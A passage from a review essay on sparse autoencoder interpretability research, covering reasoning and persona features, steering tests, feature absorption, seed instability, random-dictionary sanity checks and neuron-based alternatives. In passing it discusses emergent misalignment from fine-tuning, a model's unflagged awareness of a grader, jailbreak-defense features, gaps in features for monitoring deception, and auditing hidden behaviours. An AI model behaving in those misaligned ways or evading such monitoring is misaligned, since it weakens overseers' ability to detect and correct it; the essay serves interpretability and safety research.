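Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the top features in Gemma 3 12B, at twice their maximum activation, and measured accuracy on AIME and GPQA Diamond.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| #1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| #0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| #578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues report "minimal changes or degradations in accuracy" in their text, but their summary for general readers mentions only "little effect on benchmark performance". The table doesn't support that summary. Steering with feature #1053 cut the GPQA score by 24 points, to well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that reasoned badly but still answered should be right about a quarter of the time, so this one probably often failed to give a usable answer. Without a random feature for comparison, the experiment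 can't show whether the feature matters for reasoning or the steering was simply too strong.

Lin and colleagues did include random features when they steered the distilled Llama on MATH-500. Amplifying one feature that Galichin and colleagues' method selects raised accuracy from 86.5% to 90.4%, while amplifying a large random set of features raised it to 90.1%. The two interventions differ in strength and in the number of features, but the result makes it hard to attribute the small gains in the previous section to anything specific about reasoning.

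Steering can also work very well with features unrelated to the intended concept. Lin and colleagues examined 25 features that earlier researchers had selected for defending the distilled Llama against jailbreaks. The earlier researchers had found them by comparing plain harmful requests with disguised versions of the same requests. Of the 25 features, 21 were active almost only on the first token of the plain request. A disguise puts other text before the request, so the comparison had mostly selected features that respond to position. Steering with those 21 features raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 51% to 91%, while steering with the four that responded to content left it at 50%. Steering with a random direction of the same length as the 21-feature direction raised it to 63%.

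### Whether an accepted feature would pass

Ma and colleagues did not run their tests on a feature that most researchers already accept, so it is unclear how much a failure means. A language feature would be a good candidate. If three French words were inserted into English text, a feature for French would almost certainly respond, and because the score is the highest activation at any token, the test would call the feature token-driven. That result would not count against the feature, because a French word is French wherever it appears, whereas "wait" on its own is not reasoning.

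The counterexample search would probably find false positives for language features too. Andrylie and colleagues' "Korean" features, for example, respond to English passages about King Sejong. But a good French feature should stay active when a French text is paraphrased in French. The false negatives are therefore more damaging than the false positives. A feature may still track reasoning loosely if it is also active on some other texts, but not if it becomes almost inactive when the same sum is reworded.

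A sound feature can fail even this test. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" stays inactive because a more specific one such as "algebra" activates instead. Rewording a passage could likewise cause one planning feature to activate in place of another. Each feature would then fail individually, even though the group together tracked the planning perfectly.

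Ma and colleagues accept that their tests don't rule out such a distributed code, or features that mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) offers some support for a distributed code. It used classifiers to predict whether a reasoning step was correct from the step's whole sparse code. They were at least 10% more accurate than always guessing the more common answer, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

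The short inputs are a bigger limitation. Sixty-four tokens is about 50 words, which is rarely long enough to include a mistake, its discovery and its correction. The appendix describes truncating each trace to that length, which would leave only the opening. General Inquiry traces tend to open with stock phrases, and two of the 20 features in the published examples respond to the same one, "First, I need to". The candidate features may therefore reflect how these traces begin more than what an SAE can represent later in a trace.

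### Features for whole passages

The earlier reasoning-feature researchers do not seem to have replied directly to the critique. Galichin and colleagues published their final version in March 2026, after the first version of the critique, and kept their claims. Ma and colleagues used the same dictionary but chose their own candidate features, so they did not specifically test the 46. Lin and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.21) between a feature's score under the earlier selection method and how much context the feature draws on, which gives no reason to expect the 46 to do better.

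In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a more constructive answer. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who studied persona features at OpenAI.) They suspected that the problem comes from describing one token at a time. Their "Mean-Chunk" SAE averages activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens, so that a single word counts for less. They trained it on Qwen3.5 9B, along with two token-level SAEs that used the same data and dictionary size.

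Wang and colleagues looked in each dictionary for features that detect five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. They then tested these features, with the detection thresholds unchanged, on rewritten passages. Some rewrites kept the reasoning but dropped the cue words, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". Others kept the cue words without the reasoning, as in "Please wait by the entrance". On backtracking passages without cue words, the Mean-Chunk feature detected 66%, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

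This is the best evidence so far that an SAE feature can track a kind of reasoning when the wording changes. It also supports Ma and colleagues' finding about the usual token-level features, using a different model and a test that involves no search. However, backtracking is the most favourable example. Wang and colleagues also report a score for all five kinds of reasoning, which averages how often an SAE detects the reasoning without cues and how often it rejects cues without the reasoning. A detector that never responded would score 50%. The two token-level SAEs score 47% and 26%, and three versions of a related passage-level SAE score 59–64%.

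The Mean-Chunk feature might not pass the original search either. It misses a third of the backtracking passages that contain no cue words, so ten paraphrases would probably include three that it fails to detect, though perhaps fewer than three would reduce its activation to zero.

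## How the cases compare and how far sparse autoencoders can be trusted

In the table, "plain vector" means a difference-of-means vector or a similar direction computed without an SAE.

| Concept and study | Models | Basis for choosing features | Causal test | Check on surface cues | Result of a method without an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six emotions, Shu and colleagues | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 | Drop in the label's logit after zeroing | Ablation, patching, scaling | Removed give-away words from the stories, but not the answer word | Plain vectors won in five of seven models on an outside dataset |
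| Refusal, O'Brien and colleagues | Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.1 | Activity during one refusal, then effect when clamped | Steering | Harmless prompts only | A safety prompt stopped slightly more multi-turn attacks |
| Harm and refusal, Yeo and colleagues | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 | Closeness to a plain vector, effect on the first word | Suppression of harm features | Harmful requests in harmless wording | Plain vector served as the upper bound |
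| Misaligned personas, OpenAI | GPT-4o | Rise after fine-tuning, then effect of steering | Steering in both directions | Persona jailbreaks against other jailbreaks | No direct comparison |
| Risky code, Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Contrastive pairs and earlier investigations | Steering on one transcript | Reviewers discarded irrelevant matches | No direct comparison |
| Language of a text, Deng and colleagues | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 | Mean activation on translations | Ablation, penalty during fine-tuning | Same content in every language, but different alphabets | Token penalty lost all 30 comparisons |
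| Switch to English, Qian and Scherrer | Gemma 3 4B | Ranking, then a check by hand | Adding and removing features at one position, which failed | States copied from other sentences | Plain vector worked |
| Reasoning style, Galichin and colleagues | Distilled Llama 3.1 | Activity near ten words | Steering | None, since the words define the choice | No direct comparison |
| Reasoning strategies, Fang and colleagues | Distilled Llama 3.1, Qwen3 | Words the feature promotes, then effect of steering | Steering | Raised the keywords' logits directly | Plain vector lost, 62% to 76% on AIME |

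The evidence is strongest for language features. The texts are translations of the same sentences, so few other differences can explain why a feature separates them. The features were also useful in fine-tuning. This evidence applies to features that track the language of a text already under way. The few features that seemed specific to English did not switch Gemma's output to English.

Persona features come next. Steering with them works in both directions, while steering with random features whose activation had also risen almost never made a model malicious. In Llama, penalising similar features prevented most of the misalignment for a while. It is less certain that these features represent personas, since a feature for toxic language in general would pass most of the same tests.

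Another general weakness of steering evidence is that a direction can produce a behaviour without representing the matching concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer well for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated one. Hewitt optimised his vectors to do this, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. But OpenAI's screening of features by steering also selected directions because they worked, though its search was much weaker.

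Emotion and refusal rank in the middle of the cases for different reasons. The six-emotion study has the widest range of causal tests, but nearly all of them would give the same result if the features in late layers only made the answer word more likely. Refusal is easier to observe, but steering towards it often makes the model perform worse, and adding a sentence to the prompt can work about as well as steering.

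The evidence on reasoning is the weakest only for the claim that a feature carries out an inference. The evidence that features can trigger habits such as rechecking a step is better than most of the evidence on refusal, because Fang and colleagues compared their features with a plain vector and with directly boosting the keywords. A feature can be a good way to control a model even if its label is a poor description of what the model computes.

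### Other sizes and other seeds

A study can find a feature only if its SAE learned it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested how much this depends on the number of features in the SAE. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two from Gemma Scope. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. A feature that lowers the error carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that raises it overlaps with existing features and can replace them rather than be added to them.

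Larger dictionaries contained both kinds, so a small dictionary can miss information. But a larger dictionary can also combine features that a smaller one keeps separate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A large one might learn all nine combinations and use only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty even though "blue square" adds no new information.

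Leask and colleagues looked for compound features by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The toxic persona feature, which comes from a dictionary of 2.1 million features, could also be a compound. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

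Even at a fixed size, the features an SAE learns depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in this seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. The shared portion was 42% for SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on Pythia 160M, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

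Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of features found in a single run. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run still appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. SAEs with an L1 penalty had more features in common across runs than the newer TopK kind. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similar features in neighbouring layers of Gemma are not independent evidence for each other.

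*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reassuring account of what differs between training runs. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. On average, features reappeared about 75% of the time, but most did so either nearly every time or almost never.

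The unstable features had much less effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones being less active, and the predictions still worsened less. The unstable features also responded more often to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the stable ones.

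Many of the missing features were still represented by combinations of other features. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided it differently. For example, a direction midway between three perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.58 with each of them, so it would count as missing under the 0.7 rule even though combining the three reconstructs it exactly.

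Features that researchers chose for their large causal effect are thus more likely than most to reappear with another seed. This is a reason to trust the toxic persona feature, though the evidence comes from GPT-2, a very small model, and OpenAI's analysis used only one dictionary. Claims that a model has no feature for something, such as disgust, are much less reliable.

### Texts that a feature misses

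A feature that reappears in every run can still be inactive on texts that fit its label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests this without using labels. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 passages that activate it, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. Human raters judged 79% of the new passages that failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages used as a control. Poor imitation therefore explains few of the failures.

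Of the features tested in a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features, 1,347 had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The paper calls this "many", but 82 is only 6% of the 1,347. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 at a million.

However, the test excluded rare features and those that stopped responding when the researchers shortened the passage. For the autoencoder with a million features, this removed 79% of the sample. Both filters could easily exclude a feature for deception over a long task, so the averages are weak evidence about the features that matter most for monitoring. Even a feature with a sensitivity of 0.86 would miss about one relevant passage in seven.

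Feature absorption is one cause of such misses, and it results from the same L1 penalty that produces "blue square". Suppose the model's activations on a text about algebra contain two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for mathematics and one for algebra. Two separate features would each need an activation of 1, for a total L1 penalty of 2, while a single compound feature would need an activation of only 1.41. Once the SAE has learned the compound feature, the mathematics feature has to stay inactive on algebra, or the reconstruction would include the mathematics direction twice.

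The "mathematics" feature then covers mathematics except algebra, though a reader could not tell this from its most activating texts. Zeroing it would leave the model's representation of algebra intact. Paulo and Belrose mention a similar example, in which a feature for words beginning with L can be inactive on "lion" because that word has its own feature.

Absorption could also affect how researchers sort features. Yeo and colleagues separated refusal features from harm features by counting categories. If requests about weapons had their own refusal feature, which had absorbed the general one, this method would wrongly classify the weapons-specific feature as a harm feature.

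### Simple baselines

These flaws matter more because SAE features did not outperform the alternatives in two large 2025 evaluations described by Peng and colleagues. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested them on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Classifiers trained on SAE features of Gemma 2 9B never did better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations, even when examples were scarce, one class was much larger than the other, or some labels were wrong.

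The other evaluation, AxBench, covered 500 concepts. Four baselines, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than SAE features did. For steering, an AI judge scored whether each answer was fluent, was relevant and contained the concept, and prompting and fine-tuning both scored higher than the SAE. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority in response to such results, although the company released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

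The detection result is hard to dispute because, as Peng and colleagues explain, an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information about a token than the activation it came from. The steering result depends more on how researchers choose the feature. AxBench used the feature that best predicted the concept in a text, but Arad and colleagues found that, in late layers, the tokens that activate a feature rarely match the tokens it promotes. Fang and colleagues instead chose features by the words they promote, and these features beat plain vectors at steering.

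### Random dictionaries

If an SAE's features reflect something in the model, random features should do much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first on artificial data. (Five of the six researchers also worked on the study of reasoning features near words such as "perhaps".) They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated activations, each with about 20 directions active. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

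When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered three out of 3,200.

The artificial data poses a more crowded problem than the real one. Its active directions numbered 20% of its dimensions, compared with 3–14% in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B. Still, TopK's near-perfect score shows that the problem can be solved in the simpler case, and the other designs explained much of the variance with mostly wrong directions.

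The second test used real activations from Gemma 2 2B and three SAEs whose training was restricted. One kept its random initial decoder directions throughout training. Another kept its random initial encoder weights, which largely determined what would activate each feature. In the third, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

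Only the third version came close to a fully trained SAE. Its label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE, and it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%. On a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak, it matched or beat the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these standard measures aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

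I think this is right about the measures, but the third version is much less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point can reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any concept, while the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.1. With fully random directions, the explained variance fell to 58%, and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Learning the directions clearly helps, even if they don't have to move far.

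The result for detecting concepts is more troubling. Korznikov and colleagues used contrastive selection, choosing the single feature that best separated texts with a concept from texts without it. The chosen feature had an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing, in both the trained SAE and the SAE with fully random directions. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will separate any two sets of texts.

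This and the earlier finding that label scores barely distinguish trained language models from random ones undermine any claim that rests only on contrastive selection and a plausible label. Wu and colleagues' emotion spaces, built from about half the dictionary, are the most vulnerable to this criticism. The persona features are better supported because the researchers chose them by their effects.

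### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results all concern known concepts, where someone names a concept such as basketball players or flattery and the SAE has to detect or produce it. They think SAEs are most useful for questions whose answer is itself a concept, such as what makes people click on a headline, or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. Logistic regression can't supply a list of candidate answers to either question. The concept can already be known to science, as long as the researcher couldn't have named it in advance as the answer.

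OpenAI's work on misalignment fits this argument best, since the researchers had not named sarcasm or understatement in advance. The refusal and six-emotion studies mostly fit it too. They began with named concepts, and methods without an SAE did about as well or better.

Other cases fit less well. SAE features beat the alternatives for unwanted Chinese text in SASFT and for backtracking in Fang and colleagues' experiments, although both are known concepts. LangFIR's language features also narrowly beat a difference-of-means vector. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that positive results with known concepts are becoming more common. Careful feature selection may therefore matter at least as much as whether the concept was known in advance.

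Features missing from the dictionary are also a bigger problem for discovery than for detecting known concepts. A researcher can measure how often a feature for detecting Chinese fails, but has no such test for concepts they don't yet know to look for. In Claude Mythos Preview, no SAE feature for awareness of a grader was active, although the activation verbalizer's summaries repeatedly mentioned a grader. For discovery, it is now more relevant to compare SAEs with tools like the verbalizer than with logistic regression.

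Researchers can test a discovery made with an SAE without continuing to rely on the SAE, though. Once a feature suggests that sarcasm is involved, they can collect sarcastic and sincere texts on the same subjects, compute a plain vector from them and repeat the steering. If the effect remains, it no longer matters much whether an SAE trained with another seed would have found the feature.

### Reading a feature from its weights

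Features are usually labelled from the texts that activate them. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) instead compares each feature's weights with the language model's weights. The encoder weights show which input tokens would activate the feature, and the decoder weights show which output tokens it promotes. Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if its top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on a few of them.

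By this test, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B are semantic on the output side. In both models, the share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rises from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when they varied the thresholds.

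Ablation confirmed the predictions. Removing a semantic feature typically changed the logit of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing a comparable non-semantic feature active at the same position changed it by 0.02 to 0.13.

The test finds features tied to particular words, so "semantic" is a misleading name for the property. A feature that promotes spellings of "http" would pass, while a feature for a narrator who is lying might promote no particular word and would then fail. Features that pass are especially common in the last layers, where the strongest emotion results come from and where Fang and colleagues steered reasoning. The test therefore supports reading many late features as promoters of words.

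Some of the other features help direct attention. Liu and Deng calculated how each feature would change what the next layer's attention looks for and which tokens it finds. Removing the features that stood out changed the predicted attention at least nine times as much as removing matched features, and often far more. A feature for "maybe" or for a harmful request could also help direct attention, and describing the texts that activate it would not reveal this.

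### The return to neurons

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed too confusing to study. Several researchers have recently challenged that premise. A neuron in an MLP block adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so the block's output is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\,w_j$$

apart from any constant term. This has the same form as an SAE's decoder, but the model itself computes these activations and uses these vectors, so there is no reconstruction error. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features do.

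Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire makes the boldest version of the argument. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3 32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata thinks many neurons seem to mix unrelated jobs because they come to respond to new things by association with old ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

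Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied neurons in a Qwen model that sends each token through a few of its many small MLP blocks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted whether they would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy. However, the test used random text for comparison, which is much easier to reject than text that nearly fits the description.

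The sparsity result varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within that limit, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons at each token, and the largest 21.5%. But the largest has so many more neurons that it still had to keep about twenty times as many. A researcher explaining one token would therefore have more neurons to read in the larger model, even if each had a clear meaning.

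Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons do rather than what activates them. It describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The neuron from 2023 that responds to citations, HTTP requests and Korean text might also seem more coherent if someone examined its output.

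In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety. They found that neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers, a weakness SAE features largely share. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

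Neurons might not directly replace the SAEs in the table, because most of those SAEs read the residual stream, which combines the output of many neurons and attention heads. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the neurons, where the overlap would cause too much noise. If so, neurons could be interpretable while the residual stream still needed a dictionary.

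Emergent misalignment would be a good test, because Shone and Dunlap included it in their audits and OpenAI had already studied it with an SAE. Running both methods on the same fine-tuned model, with the same number of candidates to inspect, would show whether the SAE reveals anything the neurons don't.
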